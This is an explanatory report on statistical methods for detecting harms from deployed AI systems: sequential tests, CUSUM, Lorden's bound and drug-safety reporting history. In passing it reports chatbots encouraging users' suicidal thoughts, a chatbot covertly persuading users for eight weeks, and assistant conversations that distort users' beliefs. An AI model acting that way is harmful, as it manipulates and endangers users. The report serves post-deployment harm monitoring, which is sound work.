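# Detecting harms in deployed AI from delayed and aggregated feedback

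## What late, sparse and aggregate harms are

Companies test an AI system before release, then monitor how it behaves in use (post-deployment monitoring). They can detect some harms without statistics. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, for example, the police write a report and the operator knows within hours. Other harms are much harder to detect because people suffer them months after using the system, tell nobody, or cannot know that the system played a part. To detect these harms, someone has to infer from incomplete records that their rate has risen, early enough for the finding to be useful. Statisticians and engineers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1920s, first for factory production, then for medicines and vaccines, and more recently for machine-learning models.

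A harm is *late* when the outcome that would reveal it takes weeks or years to occur. In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a reading with AI support, in which software sorted the images for one or two readers and helped them spot cancers. The possible harm was a missed cancer, which only comes to light when a doctor finds it later. The researchers therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. All the women had completed this follow-up by December 2025, according to Lund University. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with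 AI and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported reading was no worse by the trial's criterion. This result came almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and evidence of harm would have taken just as long.

A harm is *sparse* when few of the people it affects report it, however common it is. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news stories, held two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimates are rough, since they apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and they count bad responses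 rather than injuries. But even if they are ten times too high, there were tens of thousands of such conversations for every matching entry.

The third difficulty is that some harms appear only in an *aggregate series*, meaning counts or averages over a population and a period, with no record linking each harm to one person's use. Persuasion is an example. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. People change their minds for many reasons, so nobody could attribute a particular participant's change to the chatbot. The effect appeared only as a difference between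 group averages, which the experiment could measure because it had a randomly chosen comparison group. A company with one chatbot and a national opinion poll has no such group. To detect a 1-point shift between two polls with 80% probability, it would need about 39,000 respondents in each, and it still could not separate the chatbot's influence from that of the news.

One harm can have all three properties, and many probably do.

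### Exposure, baseline rate and reporting rate

*Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could occur: doses of a vaccine, miles of driving, conversations with a chatbot. It is the denominator that turns a count of harms into a rate. The *baseline rate* is the rate of the harmful event that one would expect if the system added no new harm. It is seldom zero, because some people who talk to a chatbot would have hurt themselves anyway. The *reporting rate* is the share of harms that anyone reports. Together they give the number of reports to expect:

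expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Reports may double because the system got worse, because twice as many people used it, or because a newspaper story prompted more users to complain. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which a user sought support of this kind grew from 4 million to 12 million between 2024 and 2025, while the number that went badly grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm rose by two thirds, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. That fall is uncertain because it rests largely on OpenAI's own evaluation of its newer models. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, they found only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

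Reporting rates are low even where professionals have a duty to report. *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a review of drug-safety failures, cites a survey of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. For AI products, the nearest figure comes from feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers using an in-house coding assistant and found that they rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations. A thumbs-down on code is hardly a report of harm, and people might report serious harms more often, but around 1% is a reasonable guess at the reporting rate for a consumer product.

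Drug-safety investigators use these quantities to calculate how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given the background incidence and the extent of exposure. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating the calculation with the cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. If only 1% of harms are reported, multiplying by ten would still account for only a tenth of them.

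### From the harm to a decision

Several stages separate a harm from any action on it, and each takes time. First, someone has to notice the harm and connect it with the system, which may never happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs or substitute the assistant's judgment for their own. Severe cases were rare; the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received more approving ratings than average. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them later regretted it. Early ratings would therefore mislead anyone looking for this sort of harm.

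Somebody has to report a harm before it can appear in the data. The time from the harm to its appearance there is the *reporting delay*, and it varies widely. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day. Rules can shorten the delay. California, for example, gives companies that test self-driving cars ten days to report a collision.

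In the next stage, aggregation, someone groups similar reports and counts them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one bad experience need not mean anything is wrong with the system, but many similar ones may. Sometimes the public groups reports informally, as when complaints on social media led OpenAI to withdraw an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, but that works only for problems that make popular posts. A poor source also makes the count unreliable. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database gained zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while California's mandatory collision reports reached as many as 22. The two sources do not cover exactly the same events, but the correlation Abraham and colleagues measured between them, just 0.12, is lower than one would hope.

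An *alert* occurs when a monitoring statistic, computed from those counts, crosses its threshold. If the harm rate has not risen, the alert is a *false alarm*. If it has, the time from the start of the rise to the alert is the *detection delay*. People go on being harmed for at least that long, because someone still has to investigate the alert and decide what to do.

### A harm that doubles

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and a certain harm occurs in 1 conversation per 100,000, or 100 times a day. Then a new version of the model doubles the rate, to 200 harms a day. If the company could see every harm, it would notice the change by the first evening, because daily counts around 100 vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, and 200 is about ten standard deviations above the usual average.

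Now suppose that 1% of those harmed report it. The company used to receive an average of one report a day and will now receive two. If harms occur independently, so that daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the company received two or more reports on 26% of days before the change and will receive one or none on 41% of days after it. A single day's count therefore provides very little evidence of the change, even though 100 more people are being harmed every day.

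Those figures assume that reports arrive at once. Let the reporting delay instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, which means that a report still on its way has the same chance of arriving on each day. Harms from the first day have had almost a week to produce reports by day 7, and harms from the last day have had almost no time. For harms spread evenly over the first T days, with a mean delay of m days, the share of their eventual reports that has arrived by day T is

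1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

With T = 7 and m = 30 this comes to 0.108. The first week's 1,400 harms will eventually produce 14 reports, but only one or two of these, about 11%, arrive by day 7. Reports of older harms are still coming in, so the company receives 7.8 reports that week on average, compared with 7 in an ordinary week. Eight or more reports arrive in 40% of ordinary weeks.

After 30 days the expected total is 41 reports instead of 30. That begins to suggest a problem, since chance alone would produce 41 or more in about 3% of ordinary months. By then the new version has caused 3,000 additional harms. Vaccine-safety teams have ways to correct for reports that have not yet arrived, but these corrections need a good estimate of the delay and cannot supply the missing reports.

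### Why tests before release miss it

Testing before release could easily have missed the problem. Suppose the company ran 10,000 test conversations and found no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the rule of three. For 10,000 clean conversations, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000. That is 15 times the doubled rate in the example, and would mean 3,000 harms a day in a service of this size.

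Drug-safety staff apply the same rule when a trial has turned up no case of a suspected side effect. The rule gives only an upper limit on the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using this limit to label how common a side effect is can make an unobserved effect look more frequent than it is. For the chatbot, the limit is so high that the 10,000-conversation test barely separates the old model from one with double the rate of harm. The old model would pass 90% of the time, and the model with the doubled rate would pass 82% of the time. The company would need about a million test conversations to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence (about 10 harms expected from the old model and 20 from the new), and a grader that never missed a harm.

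Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same mismatch in current practice, where evaluations contain hundreds to thousands of queries but deployed models answer billions a day. They partly get around it by estimating the *probability* that a query produces bad output, which can be tiny but measurable, instead of recording only whether it did. They then extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to the riskier ones that a larger sample would contain. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information fell within a factor of ten of the truth, which is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation. The method requires developers to know which behavior to look for, recognize it in the output, and draw test queries that resemble real use. It doesn't work for harms that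 can't be recognized in a single output, such as a tumor that a radiologist misses or a slow drift in users' opinions.

### Checking every day

So the company has to watch the reports after release, but running an ordinary significance test every morning makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the company runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. If the company keeps testing as the data grows and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

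Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the effect for a trial comparing two equally good treatments. The chance of at least one significant result is 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. The chance grows slowly because each test reuses most of the data from the one before. With unlimited testing, however, a false alarm is certain, because the test statistic varies randomly and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. A company that checked daily for a year would run between 100 and 1,000 tests, so it would have roughly an even chance of declaring a harm that does not exist.

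Testing each day's reports separately does not help. In the example, where one report a day is expected, a 5% test raises an alert when four or more reports arrive on the same day. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual chance of that on an ordinary day is 1.9%. A single type of harm would still produce a false alarm every 53 days on average, or about seven a year. A company that tested 100 types this way, each with one expected report a day, would have almost two false alarms to investigate every day.

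## 1945 to 1971: Sequential tests and the trade-off between false alarms and delay

In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, devised a test that lets analysts check the data after every observation. The review *Sequential Analysis* (Lai, 2001) traces the work to wartime demand for more efficient testing of anti-aircraft gunnery. Wald set out the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and most later methods for monitoring harms build on it.

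### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test compares two exact hypotheses. Suppose a company receives an average of 10 reports of some harm in an ordinary week, and wants to know whether a new version of its model has raised the average to 15. Each week it works out how probable that week's count would be at the higher rate and at the lower one, divides the first probability by the second, and takes the natural logarithm. The result is the *log-likelihood ratio*. It is positive when the count favors the higher rate and negative when it favors the lower one. For Poisson counts with a mean of μ₀ at the baseline and μ₁ after a rise, a week with x reports contributes

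x × ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀)

which here comes to 0.405x − 5. So 13 or more reports are evidence of a rise, and 12 or fewer are evidence against one. The company keeps a running total. If the total reaches an upper boundary, the company stops and concludes that the rate has risen. If it reaches a lower boundary, the company stops and concludes that the rate has not.

The error rates that the company will accept determine the boundaries. If α is the chance of finding a rise that isn't there and β is the chance of missing one that is, Wald's upper boundary is ln((1 − β)/α) and his lower one is ln(β/(1 − α)). Every sequence of counts that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as probable at the raised rate as at the baseline, where A is the likelihood ratio at that boundary. Together these sequences have probability 1 − β at the raised rate, so at the baseline they have probability at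 most (1 − β)/A. Setting this limit equal to α gives A = (1 − β)/α, and the logarithm of A is Wald's upper boundary. The same argument with the two rates swapped gives the lower one. With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. The actual error rates differ slightly from the intended ones because the total usually jumps a little past a boundary.

A fixed-size test has to collect enough data to settle close cases, but most cases are not close, and a sequential test can end those early. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. For a smaller stream of reports, with a baseline of 1 a week and a possible rise to 1.5, a fixed-size test with 5% error rates needs about 54 weeks of data. Wald's test with the same error rates needs about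 25 weeks on average if the rate has risen and 28 if it hasn't, ignoring how far the test statistic overshoots the stopping boundary.

That saving of about half is typical. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for an idealized stream of continuous data, which closely approximates many real tests. When the two error rates are equal, the average saving is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%. It is always between 36% and 75%, and reaching 70% requires error rates of about 2 in 10 million. The saving can be smaller when the error rates are unequal. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, their formulas give a saving of 35% when there is harm and 79% when there is none.

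These averages hold only if one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. If the true rate lies between them, the total may take a long time to reach either boundary, and Lai notes that the test can then require considerably more data on average than a fixed-size test.

### When the harm can begin in any week

Wald's test is suited to checking, for example, whether a new version has been worse since its release. A monitoring team needs to detect a change that may come later, because the harm rate may be normal for months and then rise after an update or after a new group of people starts using the product. In the example with 10 reports a week, a company using Wald's test would reach the lower boundary after about three weeks, conclude that the harm rate was normal and stop monitoring.

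Removing the lower boundary doesn't solve this. At the baseline rate, the running total falls by an average of 0.95 a week, so after a quiet year it is about −49. If the rate then rises to 15, the total climbs by an average of 1.08 a week and takes 45 weeks just to get back to zero.

Factory inspectors already had a method that ignored old data. On the control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, an inspector compares each new sample with fixed limits. This catches large changes quickly, but it has the same weakness as testing each day's reports separately: several slightly high samples in a row never add up to anything. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to accumulate evidence without accumulating the quiet past. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, starts at S₀ = 0 and updates the total every week:

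S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio for week t)

An alert occurs when S_t reaches a threshold h. The table covers eight weeks of invented counts. It uses the log-likelihood ratio for a rise from 10 to 15 and h = 5.56, the logarithm of 260. The last column shows a related statistic discussed below.

| Week | Reports | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 | 0.26 |
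| 2 | 13 | +0.27 | 0.27 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.95 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 16 | +1.49 | 1.49 | 8.98 |
| 5 | 14 | +0.68 | 2.16 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 17 | +1.89 | 4.06 | 137 |
| 7 | 12 | −0.13 | 3.92 | 121 |
| 8 | 18 | +2.30 | 6.22 | 1,211 |

In weeks 1 and 3 the total would go negative, so it goes back to zero. It passes the threshold in week 8, although no single count is extraordinary, because a Poisson count with a mean of 10 reaches 18 or more about once in 70 weeks.

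The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains the reset as repeating Wald's test. Whenever the evidence favors "no change", the inspector discards it and begins a new test, with the lower boundary at zero. Page chose zero by intuition, and others later proved him right. The reset also removes the need to guess when the harm began. S_t equals the largest total from starting the sum in any past week, so it reflects the start date that makes the case for harm strongest. After an alert, the last week at zero gives an estimate of that date. In the table, this would put the start of the rise in week 4.

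The *Shiryaev–Roberts statistic*, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed in the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates instead of picking the largest. If L_t is the likelihood ratio for week t, before taking the logarithm, then

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × L_t, starting from R₀ = 0

As long as nothing has changed, the expected value of R_t rises by exactly 1 a week. A false alert at R = 260 therefore takes at least 260 weeks on average, which makes the threshold easy to set. In the table, R_t also passes 260 in week 8. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), CUSUM should do better on the worst-case delay and Shiryaev–Roberts on a delay averaged over possible start dates. They perform about equally well, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of baseline.

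### Average run length and Lorden's bound

With a fixed CUSUM threshold, too, a false alarm is certain sooner or later, so it makes little sense to ask for a 5% chance of one. Statisticians instead use the *average run length*, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually written γ. (Some newer methods do limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the e-values and e-detectors covered later in connection with machine-learning models extend both approaches.)

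*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high, so the risk is about the same every week. With an average run length of γ = 260 weeks, the chance of a false alarm is 18% in the first year and 63% within five years.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out the terms of this exchange. Much of his early work on the subject came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory nearby, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules for reacting to a change and showed that they come close to the best possible performance as false alarms become rare. He measured a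 rule by its worst-case delay, meaning the expected delay when the change comes at the least favorable moment, after the least favorable run of data. For any rule with an average run length of at least γ,

smallest worst-case delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the data after the change and the data before it. This is the average log-likelihood ratio of one observation once the change has happened:

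D = Σ f₁(x) × ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

Here f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of observing x before and after the change, and the sum is over all possible values of x. D is zero if the two distributions are the same, and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the logarithm is natural, D is measured in nats.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to text from language models, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and an average run length of γ requires ln γ nats before an alert, so the wait is ln γ divided by D. The ln γ comes from Wald's test. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new one-sided Wald test every week and raising an alert when any test reaches the upper boundary. As Lai explains, Lorden proved that if each test has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever raising a false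 alarm, the whole series goes at least γ weeks on average without one. A Wald test achieves that error rate with a boundary of ln γ.

For CUSUM, the worst moment for a change is when S_t is at zero, because a positive total is already closer to the alarm threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee's *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) calls Lorden's criterion somewhat pessimistic for this reason. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* studied a milder criterion, the expected delay given no earlier false alarm, but the delay is again ln γ / D to first order. In 1986 George Moustakides strengthened Lorden's result by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any average run length, not just in the limit, provided that both distributions are known and the observations are independent.

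### Five weeks or a year

For Poisson counts whose mean rises from μ₀ to μ₁, D = μ₁ × ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀). A rise from 10 to 15 reports a week provides 1.08 nats of evidence a week. If the company accepts one false alarm per 260 weeks, it needs ln 260 = 5.56 nats, so the first-order delay is about 5 weeks. A rise from 1 report a week to 1.5 is also 50%, but it provides a tenth as much evidence each week, so the delay is about 51 weeks.

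Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 = 2.3 nats to the requirement, however rare they already are. Meeting it takes about 2 more weeks in the first case and 21 in the second. A company with plenty of reports can therefore make its alerts very reliable by waiting slightly longer, while one with few reports has to wait much longer.

These approximations are poor when reports are sparse. Lorden's formula becomes accurate as γ grows, and a γ of 260 weeks is not long compared with the roughly one year needed to gather the evidence. At a threshold of 5.56, the average run length would be about 1,400 weeks in the first case and 4,600 in the second, so the company could lower its threshold and still meet its target. The last two columns of the table below use a correction that David Siegmund published in 1985, which accounts for the jump past the threshold and the time the CUSUM spends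 near zero.

| Rise in weekly reports | Evidence per week (nats) | First-order delay, γ = 260 | First-order delay, γ = 2,600 | Corrected delay, γ = 260 | Corrected delay, γ = 2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 1.08 | 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.108 | 51 weeks | 73 weeks | 22 weeks | 42 weeks |

The correction more than halves the delay for the smaller stream at γ = 260. Making false alarms rarer still adds about 2 weeks of delay for the larger stream and 20 weeks for the smaller, almost the same as without the correction.

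This trade-off matters to anyone who watches many harms at once. A company that runs 100 such monitors, each with an average run length of 260 weeks, will get a false alarm every two or three weeks, far fewer than the two a day from testing each day's reports separately. To get only one false alarm in 260 weeks across all the monitors, it must raise the average run length of each to 26,000 weeks. That adds about 4 weeks to the delay in detecting a harm with 10 reports a week, and about 43 weeks for a harm with one.

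For a given proportional rise, D, the evidence per week, is proportional to the number of reports, so if a company could persuade ten times as many of the people harmed to report it, the first-order delay would fall by a factor of ten. A better statistical method could not do this, because CUSUM is already optimal for the data it receives. The size of the rise matters even more, because for small rises D grows roughly with the square of the increase, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect. With a baseline of 10 reports a week and γ = 260, the first-order formula gives a delay of between one and two weeks for a doubling and 30 weeks for a 20% rise.

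Some kinds of AI monitoring have far more informative data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates 3.5 nats of evidence per token (a word or part of a word) for measurements that change when a language model begins to make things up. At that rate, one token would supply as much evidence as 32 weeks of the smaller stream of reports. But those measurements come from the model's own output, and the harms in this report mostly happen to people after the conversation ends.

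### What breaks the guarantee

Lorden's and Moustakides's results assume that the monitoring team knows the distribution of the data before and after the change, and that the observations are independent. These assumptions seldom all hold for user reports.

A wrong baseline causes the most obvious problem, which is frequent false alarms. Suppose the true average is 12 reports a week, not 10, and no harm has begun. The CUSUM designed for a rise from 10 to 15 now drifts down by only 0.13 a week instead of 0.95, so chance easily carries it over the threshold. At a threshold of 5.56, it raises a false alarm about every 37 weeks instead of every 260 or more, as intended. If the true average is 13, the CUSUM drifts upward and will eventually raise an alarm. A 20% increase in use would move the average from 10 to 12 without any change in the harm rate. The company can correct for this by recalculating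 the expected number of reports every week from that week's exposure. For a suspected rise by a factor of r, a week with x_t reports and an expected count of μ_t adds x_t × ln r − (r − 1) × μ_t to the CUSUM. This works only if the company knows its exposure and the reporting rate stays constant.

Vaccine-safety researchers had the same problem with medical records. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes early work at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network through which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health plans monitor vaccines. The researchers tried a sequential test on two whooping-cough vaccines. They expected the newer one to cause fewer seizures, but it appeared to cause more. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely because the health plans had got better at collecting data, and the newer vaccine was in use when the rates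 were higher. Once the researchers controlled for the trend, the expected difference appeared.

Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, showed how to build monitoring schemes and approximate their average run lengths when the team knows what kind of distribution the baseline data follow but not every parameter. These schemes help when the baseline is unknown but steady. They can't distinguish a drifting baseline from a slowly growing harm, because both produce the same counts.

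Dependence between reports is harder to notice. If reports arrive in pairs, perhaps because two members of each family complain, the average is still 10 a week, but the counts vary much more, and the CUSUM treats each pair as two separate pieces of evidence. The average run length at a threshold of 5.56 falls from about 1,400 weeks to roughly 100. A news story that prompts complaints for several weeks has a similar effect. Lai proved in 1998 that Lorden's bound holds quite generally for dependent data, so long as the team calculates each likelihood ratio given all earlier data. To do that, the team needs a model of the dependence, which for user complaints would mean predicting how one week's publicity affects the next week's reports.

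The third assumption is the size of the rise. Both Wald's test and CUSUM need a specific alternative, and a poor choice can reverse the conclusion. With a baseline of 10 reports a week, a test for a doubling counts any week with 14 or fewer reports as evidence against harm. If the true rate has risen to 12, evidence against harm accumulates over time, while a test for a 20% rise correctly detects the increase. According to Davis, researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested a new childhood vaccine for both a 20% increase and a doubling, and got opposite results from the same data. Their statistician Martin Kulldorff responded with MaxSPRT, a version of Wald's test that estimates the size of the increase from the data and is now standard in weekly vaccine surveillance.

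The generalized likelihood ratio rule, a counterpart to CUSUM, tries every possible start date and every possible size of rise. George Barnard suggested it in 1959, and in 1995 Siegmund and E. S. Venkatraman showed that, for normally distributed data, it too attains Lorden's bound as false alarms become rare. It requires more computation than CUSUM because the simple weekly update no longer works and the team has to keep past data. A team that prefers ordinary CUSUM does better to design it for the smallest rise it would act on. A CUSUM designed for a rise from 10 to 12 still detects a doubling in between three and four weeks, about two weeks later than one designed for a doubling. Designing for too large a rise is a much worse mistake, as the vaccine researchers found.

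Delayed reports also break the assumption that the change is abrupt. If reports take 30 days on average to arrive, as in the earlier example, a jump in harm produces only a gradual rise in weekly reports. Lorden's delay starts when the data change, after people have begun to suffer harm. For the rise from 10 to 15, ignoring chance fluctuations, the CUSUM reaches 5.56 between 11 and 12 weeks after the harm begins, instead of 5 weeks. The extra wait is longer than the average reporting delay because, for almost three weeks, there are too few reports to count as evidence of harm.

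### Setting the threshold from costs

Teams often choose an average run length because it sounds reasonable. In the early 1960s, Shiryaev instead assigned one penalty to a false alarm and another to each period of delay, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected total. He assumed that the change has the same small chance of starting in each period. Under those assumptions, the best rule uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the change has already happened, and raises an alert when that probability passes a fixed level. Veeravalli and Banerjee show how the two penalties determine that level, although finding it requires numerical work.

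Lorden's formula gives a rougher answer that needs only arithmetic. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, W the cost of a week's delay, and q the chance that a harmful change begins in any given week. False alarms cost F/γ a week on average. Delays cost about q × W × (ln γ)/D, since a harmful change begins every 1/q weeks and takes (ln γ)/D weeks to detect. The sum is smallest when

γ = (F × D) / (q × W)

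and the CUSUM threshold is then the logarithm of γ.

Suppose the company expects a harmful change once every two years, so that q is 1/104. For the stream with 10 reports a week, an average run length of 260 weeks is best if a false alarm is as bad as 2.3 weeks of undetected harm. That might be about right if an alert leads to a few days of investigation and perhaps a temporary return to the previous model. For the stream with one report a week, 260 weeks is best only if a false alarm is as bad as 23 weeks of undetected harm. If the true ratio is still 2.3, the best setting under the formula gives a false alarm about every 26 weeks. A company with few reports should therefore tolerate more false alarms, because making them rarer delays its detection of real harm by so much.

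F should include everything that follows from a false alarm, including the attention it takes away from real problems, and W should include harm to people who never report it. q is probably the hardest to estimate, particularly for a product that changes every few weeks. The threshold depends only on the logarithm of these quantities, so a factor-of-two error in any one of them moves it by 0.69. That changes the first-order delay by less than a week for the larger stream of reports and by about six weeks for the smaller.

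## 1960s to 2000s: Finding drug harms in voluntary reports

A CUSUM needs an expected count of harms. In the mid-twentieth century, nobody could calculate one for most medicines because nobody knew how many people had taken them. In Britain, no official body collected reports of side effects. Regulators began to collect them after the thalidomide disaster, and statisticians later found a way to get an expected count from the reports themselves.

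A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1956, and the drug reached Britain in April 1958. Its manufacturer promoted it for morning sickness. The British government's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) dates the first German reports of babies with malformed limbs to 1959, but the drug stayed on sale in both countries until the end of 1961. By the review's estimate, thalidomide harmed 10,000 babies worldwide, over 500 of them in the UK.

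William McBride, a doctor in Australia, was one of those who connected thalidomide to birth defects. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) describes his 1961 letter to *The Lancet*, which reported malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. At the 20% rate, 20 exposed pregnancies would produce four babies with malformations, compared with 0.3 at the normal rate. McBride could see the difference because he knew which of his patients had taken thalidomide. A doctor with a single affected baby could not, and had nowhere to send the case to be combined with others.

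On 4 May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, chairman of Britain's new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for prompt reports of any condition "which might be the result of drug treatment". Doctors did not have to prove that the drug had caused it. Dunlop promised them confidentiality, and ministers promised never to use the reports to discipline doctors or investigate prescribing costs. The reply cards were yellow, which gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name, and within a year up to 100 were arriving each week. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) still asks people to report even when it is unclear whether the medicine caused the effect.

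Ten countries set up a joint monitoring program under the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1968. Its database, VigiBase, now holds more than 40 million reports. The American equivalent, long known as FAERS, has reports going back to 1969. In March 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, began replacing FAERS and six other databases with a single system that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The seven old databases together received about 6 million reports a year, on products ranging from vaccines to pet food.

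### What a report contains, and what it lacks

A usable report needs a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event. Details of doses, dates and other medicines taken help a great deal but are often missing. Staff code the event with MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same thing. In the United States, most reports come through manufacturers, which must pass on serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. Only 5% came directly from patients and health professionals, according to *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* (De, 2018).

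Such reports have revealed many harms. For example, Yellow Cards revealed tendon rupture with quinolone antibiotics in 1995 and seizures with the stop-smoking drug bupropion in 2001.

Voluntary reports can't give a rate of harm, because they don't show how many people were harmed or how many took the drug. Suppose a regulator has 100 reports of liver damage with one drug. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* (2018) cites estimates that people in the UK report about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of other reactions. If 10% is right, the drug may have harmed 1,000 people. That would be one patient in ten if 10,000 people took it, and one in 10,000 if 10 million did.

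### The two-by-two table

Researchers proposed statistical analysis of these reports as early as the late 1960s, but regulators and companies made it routine only in the late 1990s. Analysts usually look for *disproportionality*, which means that people report an event more often with one drug than with the other drugs in the database. They start by sorting every report into one of four cells.

| | Reports with the event | Reports without it |
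|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the event's share of the drug's reports with its share of everyone else's, and the *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) does the same with odds:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

The missing exposure figures cancel out. If twice as many people take the drug, a and b both double, and the ratio stays the same. It also stays the same if doctors rarely report side effects of old drugs, because a and b shrink by the same factor, or if they rarely report headaches for any drug, because a and c do. The cancellation is exact for the ROR and nearly exact for the PRR when the event is rare.

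The ratios measure only how unusually common an event is among the drug's own reports, so a drug that doubled the risk of every side effect would have a ratio of 1 for all of them.

Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention seizures, compared with 200 of the 50,000 reports for other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.4%, so the PRR is 5. If another drug has only 50 reports and one mentions a seizure, its share is also 2% and its PRR is also 5, but a single report could easily be due to chance.

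### Shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of reports and a significance test. Bayesian methods instead use *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimate toward 1, meaning no association, and pulls harder when there are few reports.

The *information component* (IC), which researchers at the WHO's monitoring center in Uppsala introduced in 1998, compares the observed count with the count one would expect if drug and event were unrelated. In the form now common,

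E = (a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

IC = log₂((a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

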